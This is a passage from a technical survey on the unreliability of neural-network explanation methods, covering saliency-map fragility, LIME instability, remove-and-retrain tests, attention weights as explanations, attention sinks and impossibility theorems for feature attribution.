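They repeated the sentiment experiment on 1,000 sentences with the pretrained BERT. Probes on every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies, although the advantage grew in the later layers. This shows that a probe on averaged activations is poor evidence that BERT represents sentiment, but not that BERT lacks such a representation.

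Probes for parts of speech did better: their results lost significance in most layers but kept it in the middle ones, where earlier research had also located this information. In a third experiment, Méloux and colleagues trained probes on a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They randomized the Transformer layers but kept the trained embeddings, which already contain some geography. Probes on the final layers still did better with the trained model than with the randomized copies, so training had added something beyond the embeddings. If they had randomized the embeddings as well, the trained model's advantage could have come from its embeddings alone.

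Choosing what to randomize is therefore part of defining the research question, just as choosing the images was for Guided Backprop. Méloux and colleagues regard beating a random network as a very low bar in any case. An explanation can pass this test and still be only one of several incompatible explanations that fit the same observations. They consider this problem, known as non-identifiability, the deeper cause of the false findings.

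## Small input changes and removed features

Randomization tests change the model and keep the input. Researchers have also kept the model and changed the input in ways that don't affect the prediction. On image classifiers, this often changed the explanation, though most people would expect it to stay roughly the same. Many explanation methods also change the input themselves, by removing parts of it and recording how the output changes. That works only if the model's output on the damaged input is evidence of how it handles the original.

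### A shift that cancels out

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on MNIST digits whose pixels ran from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and built a second network that cancels the shift. A neuron in the first layer computes $w\cdot x+b$. If the input moves by $m$, changing the neuron's constant term from $b$ to $b-w\cdot m$ restores the old value:

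$$w\cdot(x+m)+(b-w\cdot m)=w\cdot x+b$$

The later layers receive the same numbers as before, so the two networks have identical outputs and gradients for every digit.

The gradient and Guided Backprop maps were also identical. The gradient times input maps differed because this method gives any pixel with the value 0 a score of 0. The zero-valued pixels were the black background before the shift and the white strokes after it, so the attribution moved from the digit to the background.

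With Integrated Gradients, whether the two networks' maps matched depended on the baseline. A black baseline, defined as the lowest pixel value in the data, shifts with the data, so the maps were the same. A baseline of zeros is a black image for the first network and a white one for the second, and the maps differed. When the shift was a checkered pattern instead of a constant, the maps differed with both baselines. Kindermans and colleagues also designed a shift that made gradient times input produce a map showing a cat.

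A user who knew about the shift could move the baseline by the same amount and get the original map back. The experiment is therefore mainly a warning against treating any fixed baseline as the natural meaning of "absent". The warning also applies to text, where the usual baseline is a zero embedding. BERT adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. You could add any vector $c$ to all the token embeddings and subtract it from all the position vectors without changing any prediction, but the zero embedding would then have a different meaning. Kindermans and colleagues expected bad baselines to be harder to notice in language models, because nobody can check the result by looking at a picture.

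### Small changes to a photograph

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small changes to a photograph that alter the saliency map as much as possible without changing the predicted label. In a picture of a trailer truck, they moved the focus of the map to a cloud above the truck. They also moved every pixel up or down by 8 at random (pixel values normally run from 0 to 255). The 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30 percent on average for the gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, over 512 ImageNet photographs. This figure somewhat overstates the damage, since the random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact.

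The cause is the curvature of the model's output. If $S$ is the class score and $\delta$ the change to the image, the gradient changes by approximately

$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. In a linear model $H$ is zero and the map never changes. In a deep network the slope can turn sharply within a short distance although the score itself hardly moves.

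Ghorbani and colleagues analyse the simplest curved model, $S=g(w\cdot x)$, in which a small input change $\delta$ changes each feature's score by the fraction $(w\cdot\delta)\,g''/g'$. An attacker who moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign makes $w\cdot\delta$ equal to $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. If the weights are spread evenly and the weight vector's length is fixed, that sum grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Enlarging a colour image from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 therefore multiplies it by seven. In the experiments, explanations were indeed more fragile for the larger ImageNet photographs than for CIFAR-10 pictures.

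The gradient correctly gives the slope at both images, and the slopes differ because the network is fragile, so Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are broken. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) support this view in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, where they prove that smoother models guarantee steadier explanations, including those of SHAP.

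The network isn't responsible for all of it, however. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how fast an explanation $E$ can change near an input:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{x'\text{ near }x}\frac{\lVert E(x)-E(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

Methods that perturb the input were less stable than those based on gradients, even on the same model. LIME was particularly unstable on MNIST because it scores whole patches of pixels, and a little noise can change which patches it selects.

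They also ask whether an explanation should be steadier than the model it explains, and answer that it depends on the purpose. An engineer looking for faults wants to see every quirk of the model, while someone who hopes to learn about the subject matter wants only what holds for similar inputs. Stability is easy to achieve. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME can change no faster than the model's largest gradient divided by $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise they add. More noise makes the explanation steadier, but it then describes the model's average behaviour over a wider region, so a stable map is not necessarily a faithful one.

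### Different explanations from run to run

LIME can give different explanations for the same model and input. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest on breast cancer data and ran LIME 100 times on one case, asking each time for the five most important features. Each run used 1,000 randomly altered copies of the case. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied.

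The random copies are one cause. The other is LASSO, the regression method that LIME often uses to select features. At each step LASSO adds the feature that correlates best with whatever the others have left unexplained. When two candidates are nearly tied, a different sample can reverse the choice, and the error then carries over into the next step. Zhou and colleagues estimate how many copies a reliable choice would need:

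$$n'=n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

Here $n$ is the current number of copies, $Z_p$ measures how clearly they separate the two candidates, and $Z_\alpha$ is the separation required. If 1,000 copies give a separation of 0.84 and the requirement is 1.645, LIME needs about 3,800. If the two features matter equally, no number of copies is enough, so the procedure has to stop at some limit.

People with slow models tend to use fewer copies, and *BayLIME* (2020) points out that this makes the inconsistency worse. According to *Green LIME* (2025), many of the copies are also wasted because they lie so far from the original that they get almost no weight. Fixing the random seed makes every run give the same answer, but the choice between near-equal features is still arbitrary.

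### Removing features and retraining

Suppose that someone greys out the pixels that a saliency map marks as important, and the classifier's accuracy collapses. The map may be right, or the classifier may simply fail on pictures with grey holes, which it never saw in training. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, it is hard to separate the two reasons. LIME and SHAP have the same difficulty, because they compute their scores from the model's outputs on damaged inputs. (Such inputs also give a dishonest developer an opening, since a model can behave differently on them.)

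Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of the problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent when they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour. But a network trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information was still there, and the original network had failed mainly because the images were unlike those it was trained on.

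Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), uses this comparison to evaluate attribution methods. It ranks the pixels of every training and test image by their attribution scores, replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent with the average colour, and trains new networks on the result. A better ranking should make the new networks lose more accuracy. Hooker and colleagues ran the test on three large image datasets, with five training runs for each condition.

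The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did worse than a random ranking on all three datasets and at every level of removal, and no better than an edge detector. All three had seemed to work when the model wasn't retrained. Averaging noisy maps with SmoothGrad didn't help, but squaring the maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, gave results far better than random.

Surprisingly, a method that uses the trained weights can do worse than random selection. This is probably partly because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a new network can fill in scattered gaps. Hooker and colleagues observed that the two successful variants tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image. The removed pixels may also reveal the correct label, since removing the outline of a bird leaves grey pixels in the shape of a bird.

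*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found something similar on CIFAR-10, where networks lost no accuracy until Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop had removed 70 percent of the pixels. But in the same study, merely smoothing another method's map brought it level with the best scorers. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, turned this into a general objection. If $E$ is an attribution map for a model $f$, and $b$ is a fixed operation such as blurring, then

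$$I\big(f;\,b(E)\big)\le I(f;\,E)$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR score. A high score may therefore partly be a reward for blurriness.

ROAR also tests a different model from the one that the maps explain. *GANMEX* (2020) describes it as more a measure of which features matter in the dataset. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the change of model, and their own demonstration shows why it matters. They generated data with 16 features, all of which contain a large shared disturbance $\eta$, and only four of which also contain the signal $z$ that decides the label:

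$$x=\frac{a z}{10}+d\,\eta+\frac{\varepsilon}{10}$$

The vector $a$ is zero for the other twelve features, $d$ sets how strongly each feature contains the disturbance, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. According to Hooker and colleagues, the worst possible ranking puts those twelve first. ROAR gives the same result, since a retrained model loses no accuracy until all twelve are removed, whereas the original model's accuracy falls quickly.

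But a linear model can use the twelve features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it. If the original model does this, removing the features makes it worse, while the retrained model learns to subtract the disturbance in another way. ROAR then correctly shows that the data still contain the needed information without these features, but wrongly suggests that the original model doesn't rely on them. Its results are good evidence that the popular maps don't find the pixels that carry the most information, but weaker evidence that the maps misdescribe the network.

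The test also requires a lot of compute. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three repetitions, which meant 120 training runs, and left out ImageNet for that reason. Training a large language model from scratch that many times to check heat maps is not feasible.

### Deletion scores for text

Researchers who work with text usually skip the retraining. Two common scores, which DeYoung and colleagues proposed in 2020, compare the probability $p(y\mid x)$ of the model's prediction for the full text $x$ with its probability after deletion. If $r$ is the set of words that the explanation marks as important, then

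$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x\setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid r)$$

A good explanation should score high on comprehensiveness, because deleting the important words should weaken the prediction, and low on sufficiency, because those words alone should be enough to support it.

A classifier might give the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a 90 percent probability of being positive, and the explanation might mark "superb". Without that word the probability falls to 30 percent, so comprehensiveness is 0.6. With only that word it is 95 percent, so sufficiency is −0.05. Both scores look excellent, but some of the drop may come from the missing ending, because the classifier may never have seen a review that breaks off mid-sentence. Some of the drop in Hooker's test similarly came from the grey pixels.

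These scores are especially poor at exposing a fault in LIME, because LIME fits its explanation to the model's responses to deleted words, and comprehensiveness also tests the explanation by deleting words. If the classifier behaves strangely on broken sentences, an explanation that accurately describes that behaviour will score well.

A more recent measure has a related weakness. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, suspect that explanations work backwards from the prediction, which they call explanatory inversion. They look for it by adding a feature at test time that correlates with the prediction but played no part in training. For instance, they trained TinyBERT, a small Transformer, to detect sentences containing "apple" or "banana", and then inserted a word such as "peach" into 95 percent of the positive test sentences. Their inversion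 score is

$$IS=\sqrt{\frac{R^2+(1-F)^2}{2}}$$

$R$ is the correlation between changes in the attributions and changes in the output when one perturbs a feature. $F$ is the average effect of removing a feature, weighted by its attribution. The extra word raised the score from 60.9 to 70.8 percent for SHAP and from 62.3 to 68.0 for Integrated Gradients, but only from 58.0 to 58.5 for LIME.

These numbers are hard to interpret. $R$ is high when attributions closely follow the model's output, which one would expect of a faithful explanation, yet the paper contradicts itself on whether a high $R$ means more inversion or less. $F$ cannot exceed the largest effect of removing a single feature, so even a perfect explanation scores badly when single removals have little effect. Tan and colleagues also assume that the model ignores the added feature, but it was not trained to do so. If "peach" affects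 the output, an explanation that marks "peach" is correct.

### Prompts with missing words

The same questions arise for a language model. Deleting "Krusty" from "Is this the Krusty Krab?" leaves a different question, and a change in the probability of "No" partly reflects that difference. Replacing the word with a blank is also a problem, because a standard autoregressive model has no mask token like the one BERT learned in pretraining. The user has to pick a substitute, which the model may read as ordinary text.

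Experiments are needed to show how unnatural these prompts are to a language model. Language models learn from text full of typing errors, headlines and fragments, so one missing word may disrupt them less than grey pixels disrupt an image classifier. But SHAP also needs the outputs for prompts missing half their words or more.

Integrated Gradients has a similar problem, even though it doesn't delete features. When it starts from a black image and ends at a photograph, the points along its path are darkened versions of the photograph, which still look like photographs. But the points between a zero embedding and the embedding of "Krab" don't correspond to any word. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens has only 200,000 embeddings, and the model was never trained on the points between them, yet the scores depend on the gradients there. Checking completeness doesn't reveal the problem, because the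 scores add up to the right total however strangely the model behaves along the path.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, combine these problems into two conditions for a faithful attribution. *Agreement* requires the scores to predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model or its input. If $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in the raw score of an output token and $\hat\Delta\ell$ the change that the attribution implies, then

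$$|\Delta\ell-\hat\Delta\ell|\le\xi$$

for some tolerance $\xi$. *Validity* requires that training prepared the model for the altered inputs. On their account, gradient methods fail on agreement, because a gradient describes a tiny change while people want to know the effect of removing a word. Perturbation methods fail on validity, because the usual substitutes for a missing word are unlike the training data. They trace both failures to standard training, which rewards correct predictions and nothing else.

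The authors work at Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B, the model they offer as the remedy, so they have an interest in finding that explanations of ordinary models can't be trusted. The last author, Julius Adebayo, also led the 2018 sanity checks. The authors cite earlier research, including ROAR, against the older methods and add no new measurements of gradient or perturbation methods on ordinary language models.

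The division between the two conditions is also less clear than they suggest. A plain gradient fails on agreement because it assigns no credit to a feature whose effect has levelled off. But Integrated Gradients covers the whole distance to the baseline, and on text it fails on validity because its path passes through meaningless embeddings.

Attribution scores can disagree with the effects of removing features even when the altered inputs are valid. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$, setting either variable to zero lowers the output by 1, and so does setting both to zero. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both produce scores that add up to this total change of 1, so they can't give each variable a score of 1. Each method must therefore misstate the effect of removing at least one variable.

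Steerling-8B learned to fill in masked tokens, so masked words are familiar inputs for it. An explanation can then measure how much the output changes when each word is masked. ROAR also trains a network on damaged inputs, but Steerling-8B is itself the network people want to explain, which avoids the main objection to ROAR. However, if a prompt mentions a fact twice, masking either mention alone may change nothing, even though masking both would change the answer. Madsen and colleagues report that the model comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That gap may be acceptable, but the approach doesn't help someone who has to explain a model that already exists.

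None of these mechanisms requires a model that generates text. LIME also gives broken sentences to a sentiment classifier based on BERT, and Integrated Gradients gives it embeddings that fall between those of real words. By 2018, researchers already knew from image classifiers that saliency maps were unstable and that removing pixels caused problems. Sorted by mechanism, then, both problems are inherited. The move from images to text, which came before chatbots, changed what counts as an unnatural input. Model size plausibly makes the problems worse, since each query takes more compute and retraining is infeasible. Some large models also send each token to a few of many subnetworks, and a small input change that switches the route could change the explanation abruptly. Generation adds one kind of unnatural input that a classifier never receives, a prompt with a word removed followed by the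 reply the model wrote to the complete prompt.

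## Attention weights as explanations

The model computes attention weights while it processes the intact input, so they require no damaged text or artificial embeddings. They are also never negative and add up to one, so they resemble shares of the credit for a decision. Jain and Wallace quote a 2016 paper that called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models", and they describe this view as common.

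Their own classifiers applied attention once, near the end. A recurrent network called a BiLSTM reads the text in both directions and produces a hidden state $h_t$, a list of numbers, for each word. The attention layer gives each hidden state a weight $\alpha_t$, and the prediction is

$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

where $\theta$ contains the weights of the final layer and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. If "waste" gets most of the attention in a negative film review, it is natural to conclude that "waste" made the prediction negative. But the weight applies to the hidden state at that position, which may contain information from any other word in the review.

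### Different attention, same prediction

Jain and Wallace tested seven binary classification tasks, from classifying film reviews to spotting diabetes in hospital discharge notes. They also tested question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each text, they ranked the words by attention, by gradient and by how much removing each word changed the prediction. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

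Attention agreed only weakly with the other two rankings. Depending on the task, the average tau was between 0.08 and 0.47 for gradients and between 0.05 and 0.44 for leaving words out. Replacing the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately raised the agreement with gradients to between 0.48 and 0.84.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports a later objection that such comparisons assume one of the methods is nearly right. The objection is fair, since gradients and deletion have faults of their own, but it doesn't explain why agreement improved so much once the encoder stopped mixing words.

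In another experiment, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times and left the hidden states alone. The prediction often barely changed, even when one word had originally received a large share of the attention. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones without changing the prediction by more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights with close to the maximum divergence. In one negative review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01.

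It is easy to find different attention weights that give the same prediction, because the prediction depends only on the weighted sum $\sum_t\alpha_t s_t$, where $s_t=\theta\cdot h_t$ is the evidence in each hidden state. If three words have the values −4, −4 and 1, the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both give a sum of −3.5, but their heat maps highlight different words. A BiLSTM can create equal values like these by copying the evidence from "waste" into the hidden states of its neighbours.

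Diabetes was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had the disease, changing the attention weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the notes are nearly conclusive.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlations convincing but objected to the experiments with altered attention. A trained model computes its attention weights with a component learned together with its other layers, but Jain and Wallace had overwritten those weights separately for each text. They had therefore not shown that any one model would produce the misleading weights across a whole dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides *an* explanation, which need not be the only one.

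"Attention is not not Explanation" first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all, by training models that had to weight every hidden state equally. On two news datasets, this made almost no difference. F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. The paper dropped both datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

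Next, they trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary with the starting point alone. The weights varied little on sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset) but widely on notes from patients without diabetes, so finding very different weights for those notes is less remarkable.

Their diagnostic test used the attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word without its context. If the weights identify useful words, they should improve this network's predictions too. The table shows F1 scores for the original models and the simpler network.

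| Task | BiLSTM, learned attention | BiLSTM, equal weights | Simple network, BiLSTM's weights | Simple network, adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

On all four tasks, the BiLSTM's weights also worked better than weights the simple network learned for itself, so they are evidently not arbitrary. But the test shows that they point to words useful for the task, not that the BiLSTM relied on those words. ROAR similarly leaves open whether the model uses what is informative in the data.

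The adversarial weights in the last column came from models that Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained to imitate the original predictions with different attention. For each text, training minimized

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original model. TVD is the distance between their predictions, KL the distance between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards different attention. Such models exist. On IMDb, one had an average divergence of 0.615 from the original attention, close to the maximum, and still reached an F1 of 0.905. On diabetes, a divergence of 0.646 reduced F1 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention is easy to manipulate, but considerably less so than the text-by-text search had suggested.

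The two papers' findings are therefore largely compatible. Jain and Wallace showed that a heat map of attention over a BiLSTM need not identify the words responsible for a prediction, while Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned attention still contains information about which words matter for a task. Readers who want a plausible rationale can accept several for the same prediction, so the existence of alternatives is no objection to using attention in this way. But Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that the adversarial models they trained should concern anyone who wants the one faithful account of how the input led to the output.

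### Erasing what the model attended to

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, held attention to a lower standard, asking only whether it correctly ranks the hidden states by importance, whatever those states contain. In trained text classifiers, they set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the rest and ran the final layer again. The decision usually stayed the same, even in models that typically attended to ten or fewer sentences.

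They then removed hidden states from the top of the ranking down until the decision changed. Ranking the states by the gradient with respect to each attention weight often required fewer removals than ranking them by the weight itself. This was true for more than half of the texts in 10 of the 16 models whose encoders mix words. In models without an encoder, ranking by attention weight did about as well as ranking by gradient, or better.

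The encoder therefore seems to cause much of the trouble. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) supports this by changing training to make a recurrent network's hidden states more distinct. After that change, far fewer of the most attended states had to be removed to change a decision, and shuffling the attention weights changed the outputs significantly.

How well attention weights explain a model's output also depends on the formula used to compute them. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) measured how much information each hidden state carried about the model's output. The additive attention common in recurrent models tracked this information better than the scaled dot-product attention that Transformers use. The paper tested both in small models with a single attention layer,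 so the result is only weak evidence about Transformers.

### Many heads and many layers

A Transformer has several attention heads in each layer, and each head computes its own table of weights, so the attention a word receives is no longer a single number. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,024 heads for the smallest Llama 3.1 model and 16,128 for the largest.

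Different heads also give large weights to different parts of the input. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) asked Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, about the shortest field goal in a football report. One head in layer 19 gave large weights to 27, 21 and 25, the distances mentioned in the answer. Two other heads gave large weights to parts of the report that seem unrelated to the answer.

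People often average attention weights across heads, which gives every head the same importance, whether or not it affected the answer. *Robustness is Important* (2025) does this for Llama-3-8B-instruct and offers the uneven result as "a plausible explanation" for the model's sensitivity when it fits data given in the prompt.

Depth compounds the mixing that Jain and Wallace blamed in the BiLSTM. Suppose that in layer 1, token B takes 80 percent of its attention from token A, and in layer 2, token C takes 90 percent from B. The second layer's table may show no attention from C to A, but about $0.9\times0.8=72$ percent of what C receives could come from A. Barbero and colleagues derive a limit on how much a small change to token $i$ can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers:

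$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert\le C^{L}\sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\bar\alpha^{(L)}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(1)}$$

Here $v$ is a token's representation, $C$ is a constant, and each $\bar\alpha$ is the attention along one step of a path, summed over the heads, with a term for information that stays at the same token. The sum covers every path through the model, so no single table determines the influence. The bound also treats the weights as fixed, although changing a word would change them.

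One remedy is to trace attention through all the layers. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), this agrees better with gradient and deletion scores than the raw weights do. But it still uses only the weights and ignores the value vectors, which hold the content taken from each token. A head multiplies each value vector by its weight before passing it on.

### Attention sinks

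In many heads, most of the attention weight goes to a token with little or no meaning, called an attention sink. The sink is usually the first token in the sequence, which is often just a marker for the start of the text. Barbero and colleagues found that this marker received an average weight above 0.8 in 46 percent of heads in the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, 73 percent in the 70-billion model and 78 percent in the 405-billion model.

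The marker gets a large weight but has a small value vector. If a head gives it a weight of 0.9 and its value vector has length 0.1, its contribution has length 0.09. A word with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 contributes 0.5, over five times as much, although a heat map of the weights would show it as nearly irrelevant.

An attention head's weights must add up to one, so some tokens receive weight even when the head has nothing to contribute. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and attends to the start marker otherwise. In that head, the start marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe the largest, so attending to the marker changes almost nothing.

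*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) gives experimental evidence that the weight on an attention sink can contribute nothing to a layer's output. The experimenters gave the attention layers an artificial position that could attract weight but had a value vector of zero. The sink moved from the first token to the artificial position, and the models performed about as well as before.

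In an autoregressive model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) attributes the sink at the first token to this difference. It finds that later tokens average over several value vectors, which reduces their variance and leaves the first token as an outlier. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that a sink forms at the first position within two layers, even without a start marker.

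Barbero and colleagues think sinks are useful because they stop deep models from blending all the tokens together. In small models they trained, sinks were almost absent after training on sequences of 128 tokens and much stronger after training on longer ones. When a model had always seen the start marker in training, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. A deletion test would therefore also rate the marker as highly important. That rating would be correct for the model as a whole, but it wouldn't help explain why the model gave one answer rather than another.

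It is less settled whether sinks carry any content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites measurements in which a sink's contribution within a head was nearly the same for every token, which suggests that it acts as a fixed bias. *BOS Summary* (2026), on models that process images and text, cites a recent analysis arguing that the sink encodes global information that shapes the output. Either way, a large weight on the start marker would not show a user which words mattered.

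### Attention as attribution in language models

Attention sinks can distort research that averages attention. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) measured how attention declines with distance in small language models. In one Llama model, tokens 100 places back seemed to receive over three and a half times as much attention as tokens five places back. The token 100 places back was the first token in their samples, so they left that distance out.

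Dangal and Shakya also intervened on attention directly by adding a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which raised average attention to these tokens by 16 to 24 percent. Predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or the smaller Llama model, and the effects in OPT cancelled out. In a larger Llama model, predictions seemed to get worse. They conclude that average attention describes a model without showing what causes its behaviour. The evidence is thin. They ran the Llama models with only two random seeds, and they report null results at distances of 40 to 90 tokens but confirmed the shift in attention only at five. Because they added the same constant in every head, the test could also miss effects that depend on only a few heads.

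Cohen-Wang and colleagues take up that possibility. Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head. The score for a passage $s$ is

$$\tau_s=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the passage, averaged over the tokens of the reply, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the learned coefficient for that head. To find the coefficients, they delete random parts of many training prompts and record how the probability of the reply changes. After that, explaining a new reply needs no deletions.

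They report that AT2 performs about as well as methods that run many deletions for every new reply, with a fraction of the computation. It works even where a plain average over heads is quite inaccurate. Earlier work had found that attention-based methods were accurate for some language models and highly inaccurate for others, so an average may not work on a new model. AT2 predicts what deletion would show, so it inherits the problem that prompts with missing parts may be unnatural inputs.

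Another approach combines attention with gradients, as Serrano and Smith did in one of their rankings. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes a version for language models that computes new scores for every generated token. Both approaches use attention but rely on something else for evidence of influence.

The basic failure is inherited. Attention weights apply to hidden states, and by 2019 Jain and Wallace had shown on classifiers that a hidden state need not correspond to the word at the same position. Transformers make this worse because they mix information again in every layer and spread attention over thousands of heads. Sinks are inherited too. In 2019, researchers noticed heads that did nothing useful with their attention in BERT, which does not generate text. The Llama figures and the training experiments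 suggest that size and longer texts make sinks stronger. But they measure where the weight goes, not how well attention predicts the effect of removing a word, so they are only indirect evidence that attention explanations get worse with size.

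## Mathematical limits on feature attribution

The failures described so far were found in experiments on particular models, which don't rule out a better-designed score that avoids them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a limit on a whole family of methods in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a 2022 preprint published in the journal PNAS in 2024.

The family contains every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness is the adding-up property described earlier. If a method uses many baseline inputs, completeness is defined with the model's average output over them. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, the method gives each feature the score it would get if that feature's function were the whole model.

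### One score, two behaviours

Consider two models with a single feature $t$, where the baseline is 0 and the input is 1:

$$f(t)=t \qquad\qquad g(t)=4t-3t^2$$

Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give $t$ a score of +1 in both models. But $g$ peaks at $t=2/3$ and is falling at the input, where its slope is $4-6=-2$. If $t$ increases to 1.1, the output of $f$ rises to 1.1 and that of $g$ drops to 0.77. If $t$ were a loan applicant's income and the output the chance of approval, earning slightly more would raise that chance under $f$ but lower it under $g$, even though the explanation would be the same for both models.

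A feature can also score 0 even though the model depends on it. The function $h(t)=\tfrac12+|t-\tfrac12|$ is identical to $f$ for every $t$ above one half, but it equals 1 at both the baseline and the input, so $t$ scores 0.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can be done in general. For any behaviour of the model near the input and any score for the feature, a rich enough class of models contains one with both. They keep the chosen behaviour near the input, attach straight lines on either side, and tilt them until the model's average output over the baseline gives the chosen score. This requires some of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood of interest, and the class to include simple piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks of modest size can represent exactly.

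The theorem itself is about a user who looks only at the scores and has to choose between two hypotheses, for example that raising a feature raises the output, or that it lowers it. *Specificity* is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis and *sensitivity* the probability of correctly switching to the second, each for the least favourable model in the class. For every complete and linear method, and every rule for reading its scores,

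$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

Someone who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets $0.5+0.5=1$.

### How far the theorem reaches

The impossibility theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, questions about how the model behaves near the input, and users who know nothing else about the model. It does not rule out every attribution method, as the word "impossibility" in the paper's title might suggest. If the model is known to be linear, SHAP and Integrated Gradients answer such questions correctly. For SHAP, the proof covers only the common version, which fills in missing features without regard to the known ones. Integrated Gradients is complete only if the output varies smoothly enough along its path, which is doubtful for models that route tokens to different subnetworks.

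*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) misreports the result in another way, as a proof that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist". SHAP, for example, has both properties. The theorem concerns what a user can't infer from such a method.

The plain gradient is linear but not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and in the example it gives the right answers, 1 for $f$ and −2 for $g$. Bilodeau and colleagues present it as a method that succeeds, for small enough changes, where SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail. Their preprint slightly overstates this result by treating it as if one size of change could be small enough for every model in the class. The safe size depends on the model, because a differentiable function can turn at any distance from the input, however small.

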